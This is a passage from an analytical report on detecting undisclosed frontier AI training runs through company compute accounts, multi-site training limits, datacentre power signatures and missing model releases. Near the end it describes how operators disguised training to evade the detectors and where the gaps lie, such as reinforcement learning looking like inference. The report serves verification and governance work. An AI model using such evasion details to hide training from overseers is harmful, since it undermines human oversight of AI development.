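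For Google and Meta, the hard part is estimating how each company divides its chips among different uses. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation and that Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, used 46% of that capacity. The rest served cloud customers and products such as search. Epoch AI says the 46% figure involves "significant guesswork" and that the share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. If 46% is right, counting all of Google's chips as DeepMind's would overestimate the laboratory's capacity by a factor of about two. Meta similarly needs many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see.

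### Experiments, customers and final runs

OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. TechSpot puts OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running its models for users, at $7.5 billion, or 46% of the reported cloud bill. Sacra, an investment research site, puts OpenAI's inference costs at $8.4 billion, or 52% of the bill.

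Only part of the research half goes to final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. Before a final run, developers generate synthetic data and run many smaller experiments to find out which methods work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that 9.6% of it went to final training runs.

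Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that published accounts before going public. Final runs took 22.6% of spending on research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. All three spending shares probably understate final runs' share of computing operations, because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

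Epoch AI estimated the cost of the models that OpenAI had released or announced, and treated the rest of the $5 billion as experiments and other research. If OpenAI had also trained a large model in secret, that remainder would include its cost. The accounts therefore show only that about 10% of research computing went to models the public knows about, not that the other 90% went to small experiments.

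A run can also take a large share of a company's chips at one time and still be a small part of its annual spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, probably between May and September 2024. OpenAI's total capacity grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100e during 2024. If growth was steady, the company had around 210,000 H100e midway through the run, so GPT-4.5 used between a fifth and a half of its capacity.

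The best figures for 2026 come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October for its planned share sale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the filing that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of that, down from at most 44% a year earlier, and free access to Claude took at most another 7%. At least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, but the filing doesn't give separate figures for these.

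OpenAI may be moving in the same direction. Its president, Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and Sacra reports projected inference costs of $14.1 billion. If both figures are right, serving customers would take about 28% of that spending. The figures may not cover the same costs, so the similarity to Anthropic's 27% could be a coincidence. Still, the even split of 2025 now seems a poor guide to how much capacity is available for training.

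### Moving chips from research to one run

Suppose that OpenAI used half of its end-2025 capacity, about 870,000 H100e, for research. If it assigned a fifth of that half to a single run for 100 days, at 35% utilization and with 16-bit arithmetic, the run would total:

174,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about the size of Grok 4's run, the largest on record. Using half of its research chips, or 435,000 H100e, the company would reach 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, well over the run trigger of 10²⁷ FLOP. It would reach the trigger with 38% of its research chips.

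Using 38% of the research chips for 100 days takes about a tenth of a year's research computing. OpenAI's final runs took almost the same share in 2024, so a run at the trigger level would fit into a normal research budget. Nothing outside the company would have to change, including its monthly computing bill.

The example depends heavily on utilization. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and lower values for reinforcement learning. At 15%, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would take about 780,000 H100e, or 90% of the research half. OpenAI could hardly have done that without stopping most of its other research. A run of mainly reinforcement learning might not have reached the trigger.

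Capacity has grown a lot since then, which makes it easier to move enough chips to one run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, and infers roughly fourfold growth in computing capacity. For OpenAI, that would mean about 7 million H100e. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would then need 5% of the company's chips, and a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the more realistic trigger level, would need about 10%.

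Moving chips between uses is also routine. Anthropic manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware, and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that the company assigns capacity wherever it is most productive. Anthropic uses four kinds of chips, which can't always replace each other in one run, but it may have enough of each kind for one run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 470,000 H100e of Trainium chips at a single Amazon campus in Indiana at the end of 2025.

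The main obstacle to such a move is the revenue the company would give up. Anthropic says that customers want more computing than it can supply, so chips used for a secret run could have earned money instead. A developer can avoid some of this loss by renting more chips. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI counts as about 280,000 H100e. At that price, $5 billion would rent around 500,000 H100e for three months, about 50% more than the example run needs. Nothing suggests that Anthropic used the capacity for a secret run, but the purchase shows how quickly a developer can add that much capacity without building anything.

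### One site with several users

SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, and SpaceX has since added Google and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, as customers for its chips. A developer training a model at Colossus 2 would normally have only part of the site.

The share of Colossus 2 that Anthropic rents is uncertain, but we can estimate it roughly from prices. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceXAI will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, which the company expects in December 2026. If Anthropic pays the same price per H100e as Google, it will have about 940,000 H100e. About 280,000 of these are at the first Colossus site, which Anthropic rents in full. The remaining 660,000 or so would be 45% of Colossus 2's present capacity. Anthropic may well have negotiated a different price, and this estimate could easily be off by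 a third in either direction.

A site can pass the cluster trigger without any one user having a record amount of capacity. Suppose a new site opened with 3 million H100e, just above the trigger, and four companies rented equal parts. Each would have 750,000 H100e, about half of what Colossus 2 has now. An observer who treated the site as one cluster would overestimate the capacity available to any one company by a factor of four, even if they measured the site's total capacity correctly.

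Even a company that has a cluster to itself may not use all of it for one run. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would train its most advanced models there. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 GPUs. An estimate based on the whole cluster would have been about three times too high. An observer would also have had trouble checking the estimate against the model itself, since Meta announced Behemoth but never released it.

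The size of a site limits the size of a run that uses only that site. In March 2026, OpenAI's Abilene site had about 255,000 H100e. That was enough for the 174,000 in the first version of the example but not for the 334,000 needed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. OpenAI could have reached the same total at Abilene in about 131 days, or used a cloud company's larger site. Abilene now has 1,019,000 H100e, so a third of it would be enough for the 100-day run.

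### One run across several sites

A developer can also combine sites, so the capacity of one site isn't a firm upper limit on a run. The usual way is to put a full copy of the model at each site and train each copy on different data. At each step, every site computes how its data would change the parameters. The sites then exchange these changes, average them and each apply the average, so the copies stay identical.

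The amount of data to exchange depends mainly on the number of parameters. Take a model with a trillion parameters and two bytes for each proposed change. Each site has to send 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, at every step. If a step takes 20 seconds and the developer is willing to spend 2 more on the exchange:

16 × 10¹² bits ÷ 2 seconds = 8 × 10¹² bits per second

That is 8 terabits per second in each direction, which requires a bundle of dedicated optical fibres and expensive equipment at both ends. Distance is less of a problem, because a signal crosses 1,000 km of fibre in about 5 milliseconds, a tiny part of a 20-second step.

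The developer can use a much slower link if the sites exchange changes less often. If each site trains on its own for 100 steps, about 2,000 seconds, and the exchange runs in the background during the next 100 steps, the same 16 trillion bits need only 8 gigabits per second, a thousandth as much. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computation.

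Both approaches have worked in practice, though at very different scales. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres that exchanged updates at every step. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used infrequent exchanges to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents. That run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the trigger level, so it is little evidence of whether the method would work for a record run. Amazon's Project Rainier may be a much larger example.

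Inference needs far less communication between sites than training does, because text takes up very little data. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes limiting the data that can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group can still answer users' questions but can't take part efficiently in a larger training run. Inspectors with access to the building could check such a limit. An outsider might learn that a company has laid fibre between two sites, but that wouldn't show that the sites are training a model together, because cloud companies also need fast links for customers' data and backups.

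Scher and Thiergart expect developers to keep large runs in a few large data centres unless an international agreement bans such runs. That seems right for the tripwire too. A company that only wants to keep a model private has broken no rule, and splitting the run would make it slower and more expensive. It would have a practical reason to split the run only if no single site had enough free chips, as may have been the case for OpenAI in early 2026.

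### Subtracting what customers need

An observer who knows a company's total capacity could try to work out how much of it serves customers and treat the rest as unexplained:

Unexplained capacity = total capacity − capacity needed for customers

Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter version for treaty inspectors, called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors check samples of it, and the owner shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. An outsider has no register and has to estimate how much computing customers need from revenue or from the amount of text the models process.

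Estimates of serving costs based on revenue can be badly wrong, as Anthropic's accounts show. In the first half of 2025, serving customers cost the company $1.02 billion on revenue of $1.16 billion, or 88 cents per dollar. An observer who applied that ratio to the $16.29 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 would have estimated serving costs of $14.3 billion, six times the true figure of $2.38 billion. That estimate would also have exceeded the company's entire computing bill, leaving nothing for research.

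The ratio changed so much because revenue grew much faster than capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was up 1,368% on the year before and its computing costs were up 300%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The company buys most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so its capacity reflects what it expected more than a year ago. Its models also became cheaper to run. Anthropic says Opus 5.5, released in September, costs about 40% less per task than its predecessor because of lower prices and better efficiency.

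Revenue is a better guide to inference spending over a few months at one company. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's inference costs followed its revenue within 2025, and estimated that the company spent $4 billion on inference while GPT-5 was its main model. That figure includes the cost of serving free users, who need computing but pay nothing.

Models served by other companies make capacity harder to estimate. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that probably aren't counted in OpenAI's 1.9 GW. Epoch AI thinks that including them could add around 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from that service. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the chips on which Amazon and Google serve Claude to their customers, and counts all of the revenue as its own. An observer who used the same method for both companies would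 therefore get at least one of them wrong.

Counting tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, avoids the problem of prices. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so:

Chips needed = tokens per second × 2 × parameters used ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization)

Leading developers rarely publish any of the company-specific numbers in this formula. For the same amount of text, a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs five times as many chips as one that uses 20 billion. Utilization is also lower in inference than in training, and an observer who guessed 20% when it was 10% would underestimate the chips needed to serve customers by half. Two errors of that size can easily make a fleet whose chips are all accounted for appear to have room for a record run, or the reverse.

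Internal use is probably the hardest part to estimate, because it produces neither revenue nor public token counts. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That work is inference, but it falls into the same part of the accounts as training, and an observer would see it as unexplained capacity. This capacity will grow as developers hand more of their research to their own models, even if no secret run exists.

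Knowing exactly how much computing customers use wouldn't solve the problem either. If 66% of Anthropic's computing went to training, research and internal use, even its end-2025 capacity would give those uses about 790,000 H100e, more than twice what a 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs. A test that flagged any developer with enough non-customer capacity for such a run would flag every leading developer all the time.

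The accounts are much more useful for ruling out small developers. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 800 million H100e-hours under the assumptions used here. At $1.50 an hour, the low end of the prices that Denain and Wu consider, that costs $1.2 billion. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the year they examined and Z.ai spent $216 million, so neither could have rented a fifth of the necessary time. An observer can rule out such companies without knowing anything about their customers, as long as they don't have their own chips or free computing from a government.

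## Telling training from inference by physical measurements

A cluster's electricity supply might show what it is doing, which company accounts rarely do. Chips that train one model together pause at the same moments, so the site's power rises and falls in a regular cycle, while chips that serve customers have no shared cycle. Three studies from 2026 used physical signals to recognise training, and all reported success rates above 95%. Their methods are the most direct way to test premise 3, that the measured capacity serves one training run. But each method needs an instrument inside the site or on its supply line, which an outside observer normally lacks. None of the studies reports a test on reinforcement learning.

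### Why training has a rhythm

In synchronous training, the usual method for large models, every chip processes its own share of the data, then waits to exchange results with the others over the network. The chips draw close to full power while they compute, but much of the arithmetic stops during the exchange. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, this pause happens everywhere at once, so the whole site's power draw falls.

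Estimates of the cycle's length and depth vary. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* models training with 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second, in which the chips compute for 55 to 80% of each cycle and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on reducing these swings, reports that large clusters may drop 80 to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second, every few seconds. Uptime Intelligence's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) also gives a cycle of a few seconds, and reports that power drops steeply when a run saves a copy of its progress, then rises sharply tens of seconds later. Differences in the AI model, hardware and network could explain the range.

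Researchers who measured Microsoft's cloud found that training power could change by up to 37.5% of a cluster's power capacity within two seconds, compared with at most 9% for inference. In the 284 MW cluster that could complete a training run twice as large as the largest known one in 100 days, power would swing by up to about 107 MW during training and 26 MW during inference.

Power draw is smoother during inference than during training because fluctuations across servers largely cancel out. Each request starts with a short burst of power while the model reads the prompt, followed by a longer stretch at lower power while it writes the answer. Servers add and remove requests at every step, so their workloads keep changing, and separate servers don't wait for each other. If 10,000 servers each vary by 1 kW independently, their total varies by roughly √10,000 × 1 kW, or 100 kW, compared with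 10 MW if they vary in step.

Inference also has a daily pattern, because people use chatbots more at some hours than others. An observer could look for this in hourly readings, without a fast meter. A daily pattern suggests that the chips are serving customers, but the test is weak because flat readings don't establish training. A service with users around the world has flatter demand, and a company can use spare chips for internal work at night.

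The size of the power swings is not enough to tell training from inference on a shared site. Suppose that the 284 MW run took place at Colossus 2 and the site's other 962 MW served customers. If the run's power fell by 30% during each exchange, the site's power would fall by 85 MW. If the Microsoft figure holds there, inference could change the site's power by up to 87 MW within two seconds. An observer would have to tell training from inference by how regular the swings are.

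*LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power recordings from H100 chips, includes a way to measure regularity. It splits the fluctuations in a recording into K frequencies and calculates:

Spectral entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ ÷ log K

Here pₖ is the share of the fluctuation's strength at frequency k. The result is 0 if all the strength is at one frequency, and 1 if it is spread evenly. If half is at one frequency out of 100 and the rest is spread evenly over the other 99, the result is 0.65. A perfect training cycle would give a low result, and many unrelated requests would give one close to 1.

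### What the three studies measured

Ansari concluded in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that power readings alone could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. By then, nobody had published a false-alarm rate for the method. The three studies fill part of that gap and measure at very different distances from the chip.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings cover 17 open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier first labeled each recording as AI or non-AI work, then labeled the AI work as training or inference. On models it had not been trained on, it chose the right one of the three classes 97%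 of the time, whereas always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

The clearest sign of training was the parameter update. Memory speed seems to limit this step, so the chip does less arithmetic and its power draw dips. Accuracy was still about 95% when the probe ran below full speed, at 38,000 readings a second.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They collected nine of these readings once a second over 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy, and misclassified 3.06% of other workloads as training. It also detected training on chip models that were not in the data used to build it, which matters because new chips appear every year.

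The classifier had to use changes in a chip's readings over time, because a single snapshot would not have been enough to tell training from other work. When Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 kinds of non-training work on one chip model, 35% had the same balance of arithmetic and memory traffic as training.

A 3% error rate is harder to interpret for a large site than for a single chip, because chips that run the same program may be misclassified in the same way. The errors could then cover a whole site or none of it. If the errors were scattered at random instead, about 3,000 chips in a 100,000-chip site would wrongly appear to be training at any moment, and an inspector could ignore them because a record run would involve far more.

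*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, is the closest to what the tripwire needs, because it considers the case of a single meter for a whole facility. Its detector found at least 96% of simulated training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Study | Point of measurement | Readings per second | Evidence | Main result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cables of one chip | 10 million | 930 real recordings | 97% accuracy across three classes | A probe inside the server |
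| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own sensors | 1 | 1,404 real runs on up to eight chips | 98.2% accuracy, training or not | Chip readings that the operator can't alter |
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Power supply of a facility | 20 (at least 2) | Simulated recordings | At least 96% detected at 1% false alarms | A fast meter on the supply |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. The first two are the shares of recordings classified correctly, so they depend on the mix of workloads in the collection. The third is the share of training runs detected at a fixed false-alarm rate.

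### Following a cycle that drifts

A training run's cycle is harder to find because the run speeds up and slows down. Any recording can be split into frequencies, and a perfectly steady cycle that repeats once a second would appear as a narrow peak, called a spectral line, at 1 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). But every step of a real run waits for the slowest chip, and an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the run by tens of per cent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Over a long recording, these changes in speed spread the line across many frequencies, and the peak disappears.

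The facility detector deals with this by following the line as it moves, a technique from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It works as follows:

1. Record the site's power for five minutes and subtract the average.
2. Cut the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. The cycle barely drifts within one frame.
3. Measure the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz in each frame.
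4. Divide each strength by the frame's median and take the logarithm. This gives a contrast, which is high only where one frequency stands out from the others.
5. Draw a path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. Add up the contrasts along the path, and subtract one point for every frequency step that the path moves up or down.
6. Find the path with the highest total and divide that total by the number of frames. If the score passes a threshold, report training.

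Dynamic programming, a standard method, finds the best of about 10⁴⁹ possible paths without trying them all. It works through the frames in order and keeps only the best path to each frequency.

The penalty in step 5 separates training from noise. Suppose a training line is 7.4 times as strong as the median in every frame. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so each frame adds two points. If the line moves by one frequency step every four frames, the penalty subtracts an average of a quarter of a point per frame, and the final score is about 1.75. Inference also has a strongest frequency in each frame, but it jumps about at random, so a path that follows it incurs a large penalty. In one simulated inference recording, the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

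In the simulations, a test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency found 98% of runs with no added drift, but only 23% of runs with a typical drift of 0.4 Hz. The tracking detector found all the runs with that typical drift. The 96% figure comes from the largest drift in the study, 1.5 Hz.

The detector needs a fast meter. It found only a third of the runs when the meter took one reading a second, and it did equally badly when readings were averaged over a full second. Billing meters typically record totals over 15 minutes or more, so even a utility's complete billing data would not show the cycle.

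The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute recording, so a site with no large training run would produce about three false alarms over a day's 288 recordings. Combining the evidence from successive recordings prevents most of them. When the study did this for 2,000 simulated days without a large run, it raised a false alarm on only three.

A meter of this kind could also measure how long a run lasted, which photographs and company accounts do not show. If a cycle appeared in March and stopped in June, an observer could reasonably estimate the "seconds" in the run formula.

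The number of chips would be harder to estimate. An 85 MW swing could come from a 284 MW run whose power drops by 30% in each cycle, or from a 94 MW run whose power drops by 90%. At 850 W per H100e, the first run would use 334,000 H100e and the second 111,000. These estimates differ by a factor of three, which is more than the factor of two the tripwire depends on. Measuring total energy doesn't settle the question either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that power readings alone only weakly limit the possible amount of computation.

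### How far the results can be trusted

The most relevant of the three studies contains no measurements from a real facility. The researchers based their model of training on published figures, but they built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings, which are proprietary at this scale. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore holds only if real customer traffic resembles the simulated traffic. An inspector could instead set the threshold from a site's own recordings, but would first have to know that no large training run was under way during those recordings.

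The other two studies use real data, but from very small systems. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip and models of up to 21 billion parameters, and Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight chips at once. Larger runs may be easier to recognise because their chips communicate more. On a single A100, an older chip, power varied by only a few watts out of about 370 over the training cycle, since there were no other chips to wait for. But nobody has published a test on anything close to the 100,000 chips that trained GPT-6 Astra.

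The inference in these tests was also unlike a busy chatbot service. In Gargiulo and Kulp's test, the chip processed blocks of text but did not generate any, and Rahman and Tajdari did not test a server with many simultaneous users. Real services might be easier to distinguish from training, because generating text one piece at a time uses less of the chip's arithmetic capacity. But this is a guess, and the false-alarm rate for real services should be measured on customer traffic.

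Other work can have a cycle like that of training, such as a group of servers that only reads prompts and is always busy, or an overnight test of a model on a large batch of questions. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* includes a simulated test of five such non-training loads. Every detection rule labelled all five as training at least 97% of the time. The detector only detects a regular schedule, so the observer has to infer whether the work is training.

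The detector may miss some ordinary training runs because it searches only for cycles of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. *EasyRider* and Uptime Intelligence describe cycles of "a few seconds", some of which could be longer than that. An inspector could use longer frames to search for slower cycles. Equipment that sites install to protect the grid from power swings could also weaken the signal before it reaches the meter.

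All three studies also considered operators who try to avoid detection, and accuracy fell in each case. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right only 43 to 87% of the time on the hardest disguised training that was new to it. In the facility simulations, the most effective disguise still went undetected in 13% of runs after a full day. However, that disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same result in a small training experiment. A developer who only wants to keep a model private would have little reason to use that much extra computation.

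Access is the main obstacle to using the tripwire. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes power meters and similar sensors among six layers of checks for a future treaty, under which inspectors could install the sensors and protect them from tampering. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade these checks until researchers solve several technical problems, such as predicting the power pattern of a given job. An outsider has no right to install sensors, and a thermal camera can't replace them because cooling equipment responds far too slowly to show a one-second cycle.

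Utilities and grid operators are better placed. They already treat the power swings of AI training as an engineering problem, so some may have fast enough recordings. For now, these methods are probably most realistic after an alarm, when an observer could ask the owner or the utility for a few days of data. A refusal would prove nothing, but an owner whose site does serve customers could easily support that claim by sharing the data.

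### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Even for an observer with a fast meter, reinforcement learning would be the hardest case. The model generates responses, the chips update its parameters, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. Only the update physically resembles training. Generating the responses looks much like serving customers, although its purpose is to change the model.

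Generating responses can take up much of a reinforcement learning run. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) cite Olmo 3, an openly published model, in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. Turning it into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, took 17 times as much energy as turning it into an ordinary assistant. Most of the difference came from generating responses.

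But the share varies. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments at Nvidia, only 20 to 33% of the chips generated text when they used separate groups of chips. They limited the texts to roughly 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and longer reasoning would presumably have needed more chips to generate it.

What a meter would show depends on how the developer arranges the work. Sharma and colleagues compare three arrangements:

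- **Shared chips:** The same chips alternate between generating text and training. The site's power would change between the two phases, but not on a regular schedule, because each round of generation lasts until the longest response is finished.
- **Separate groups that take turns:** One group generates text while the other waits, and then they swap. The pattern would be similar, with a different group of chips active in each phase.
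- **Separate groups that work at the same time:** One group generates text continuously while the other trains on earlier responses. The first group would look much like a customer service, and only the second could show the rhythm of training.

These descriptions of the power pattern are inferences from how the work proceeds. Sharma and colleagues measured power to save energy and did not try to distinguish reinforcement learning from customer traffic.

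An observer who counted only the chips that appear to be training would underestimate the run. The example cluster's 334,000 H100e perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. If it spent 40 of those days on reinforcement learning, with three-quarters of its chips generating text, which looks like inference, the observer would miss 30% of the chip time and estimate 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is below the run trigger. If reinforcement learning took 80 days, the estimate would fall to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These shares are invented, but they show that the error can easily reach a factor of two.

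Generating synthetic data, such as text for training the next model, counts as inference and would look like inference in meter readings. Yet it can differ only slightly from reinforcement learning, since in both cases a model writes text that is later used to train a model. In reinforcement learning the text goes to the training chips soon afterwards, while synthetic data may sit in storage for months and can be produced at any site with spare capacity.

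Generating the training text with a model may take a modest amount of computation. Rahman and Tajdari note that training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. If a model of the same size wrote every word of the training text once, the writing would therefore take about a third as much computation as one round of training on that text. The fraction would be higher if the developer used a larger model to write the text, or generated many versions and kept only the best.

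### Whether the distinction can still support a trigger

One view is that physical measurements can still reveal a training run, because any new model has to go through some recognisable training. Changing the parameters takes computation that inference does not need, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that no developer can remove it without giving up the training itself. Developers still invest heavily in the first stage of training, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. A run at twice the record would probably include months of synchronous training, which a suitable meter should detect even if it missed everything that followed. On this view, reinforcement learning makes the estimate of the run's size too low, but an observer could still treat the recognisable part as a minimum and allow for the rest.

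The opposing view is that distinguishing training from inference no longer identifies the computing that matters. If developers get more of their improvements from generating and scoring text, a major advance could come from a site that appears to be serving customers for most of the year. A developer could also apply reinforcement learning to an existing model, with no new pre-training to detect. A trigger that counted only recognisable training would then become less sensitive each year, even if developers did not try to avoid it.

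Baker and colleagues' scheme avoids the problem by covering all large-scale use of AI chips, whether for development or for customers. They define large-scale use as thousands of chips for several months. Much like Scher and Thiergart's proposal, the scheme relies on compute accounting, in which the owner makes declarations and inspectors check them. The owner has to account for a block of text generation whether it is training or inference, so nobody has to classify it.

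This is the better design for a treaty, but it doesn't work well for an outside observer, who has no declarations to check. Without them, counting all computation amounts to counting capacity, and every leading developer has enough capacity for a record run. Telling training from inference is one of the few things that could narrow the list of candidates.

The distinction is therefore worth keeping for the tripwire, but finding a training rhythm is stronger evidence than finding none. A strong rhythm that lasts for months at a very large site would be good evidence of a large run, once the observer had ruled out other regular loads. The lack of a rhythm would count against a large pre-training run at that site, but it would be little evidence against reinforcement learning, so an observer should not withdraw an alarm because a site's power use looks like inference.

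## What the absence of a matching release shows

An observer who can't tell from measurements whether a site is training a model can wait to see whether one appears. Premise 4 assumes that a very large run normally leads to a public release or report, but this assumption looks weak for releases. In 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of one model, used another for mathematical research without releasing it, and deactivated a third that it never named. A matching release can still explain an alarm, but there are many innocent reasons why one might not appear.

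### What counts as a match

A released model matches a suspected run if its developer had access to the chips, it came out after the run could have ended, and training it plausibly took as much computation as the observer measured. The developer may be a tenant, so the candidate developers at Colossus 2 include Anthropic as well as SpaceXAI.

The computation is easy to check when a developer publishes the right numbers. Lockwood, in *Llama 4*, gives Meta's figures for Llama 4 Behemoth, which uses 288 billion of its 2 trillion parameters at a time and trained on over 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter used, so:

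6 × (288 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same total.

Most leading developers no longer publish how much computation they use to train their models. Epoch AI estimates it for some of these models from their test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating computation to score across models whose training computation is known, then reads off the computation that corresponds to the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across all the tests. To check the method, Epoch AI left out known models in turn and estimated their computation from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. The estimate for DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model, was 4.6 times too high.

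Errors of that size make it hard to rule out a match. If an observer suspects a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and allows for a fivefold error, any model with an estimate between 4 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP could account for it. Grok 4, estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would qualify even though that is only a quarter of the suspected computation.

The method is even less reliable for current models. The largest model in Epoch AI's check took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 1/26 of the run trigger of 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI also doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because the extra computation they use during inference affects their scores. Most leading models are now reasoning models. There are also no careful estimates for closed models from 2026.

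Other clues can conflict with test scores. OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as capable as GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. The similar capability would suggest that both models took similar amounts of computation to train, but the lower price suggests that Sol is much smaller.

### How long to wait

The waiting period should start when the run ends, but developers rarely announce that date. For recent models, the evidence mostly gives an upper limit on the gap between training and release.

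| Model | Evidence about the end of training | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-4.5 | Probably September 2024 | February 2025 | About 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Some training apparently unfinished in July 2026 | September 2026 | Probably under 2 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | After 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | At most 6 months |

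The GPT-4 date comes from OpenAI's system card, a safety report published with the model. The date for GPT-4.5 is Epoch AI's estimate of when training ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company paused some of GPT-6 Astra's training after a security incident that July, so that training must have ended later. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 18 May, so its training can't have ended before then.

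These gaps start at the end of all training. Most of the computation may have finished months earlier if the developer spent the remaining time on a smaller amount of reinforcement learning. The table also leaves out models that never reached the public, so it understates the typical wait.

It seems reasonable to wait seven months after the estimated end of a run before treating the lack of a matching release as evidence. For a site, the observer has to add the length of the run, so with a 100-day run the wait would be more than ten months from the day the site opened.

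The record would probably change during that wait. If the size of the largest run grows fivefold a year, it grows about 2.6-fold in seven months, so a run that was twice the record when it ended would no longer stand out. The observer should therefore compare the run with the record at the time of the run.

Waiting also gives the developer months to use the model internally. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as intended, before staff can use it. Internal use is therefore a separate stage that can begin long before release. An observer who thinks a run has passed the trigger could reasonably ask the owner about it at once and still wait before drawing conclusions from the missing release.

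### Why a run may not lead to a release

The simplest explanation for a missing release is that the run hasn't finished. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, and that the model was still in training. According to N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?*, training had begun on 28 August, and OpenAI was already testing the model on unsolved problems in the first days of September. A developer can evidently start using a model long before outsiders should expect its release.

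The model may not have involved a new pre-training run. *Path to Astra* says that OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement-learning run on 28 August, the same date N+ gives. If that run produced the mathematics model, the advance came from further training of an existing model, which is hard to recognise from a site's power use.

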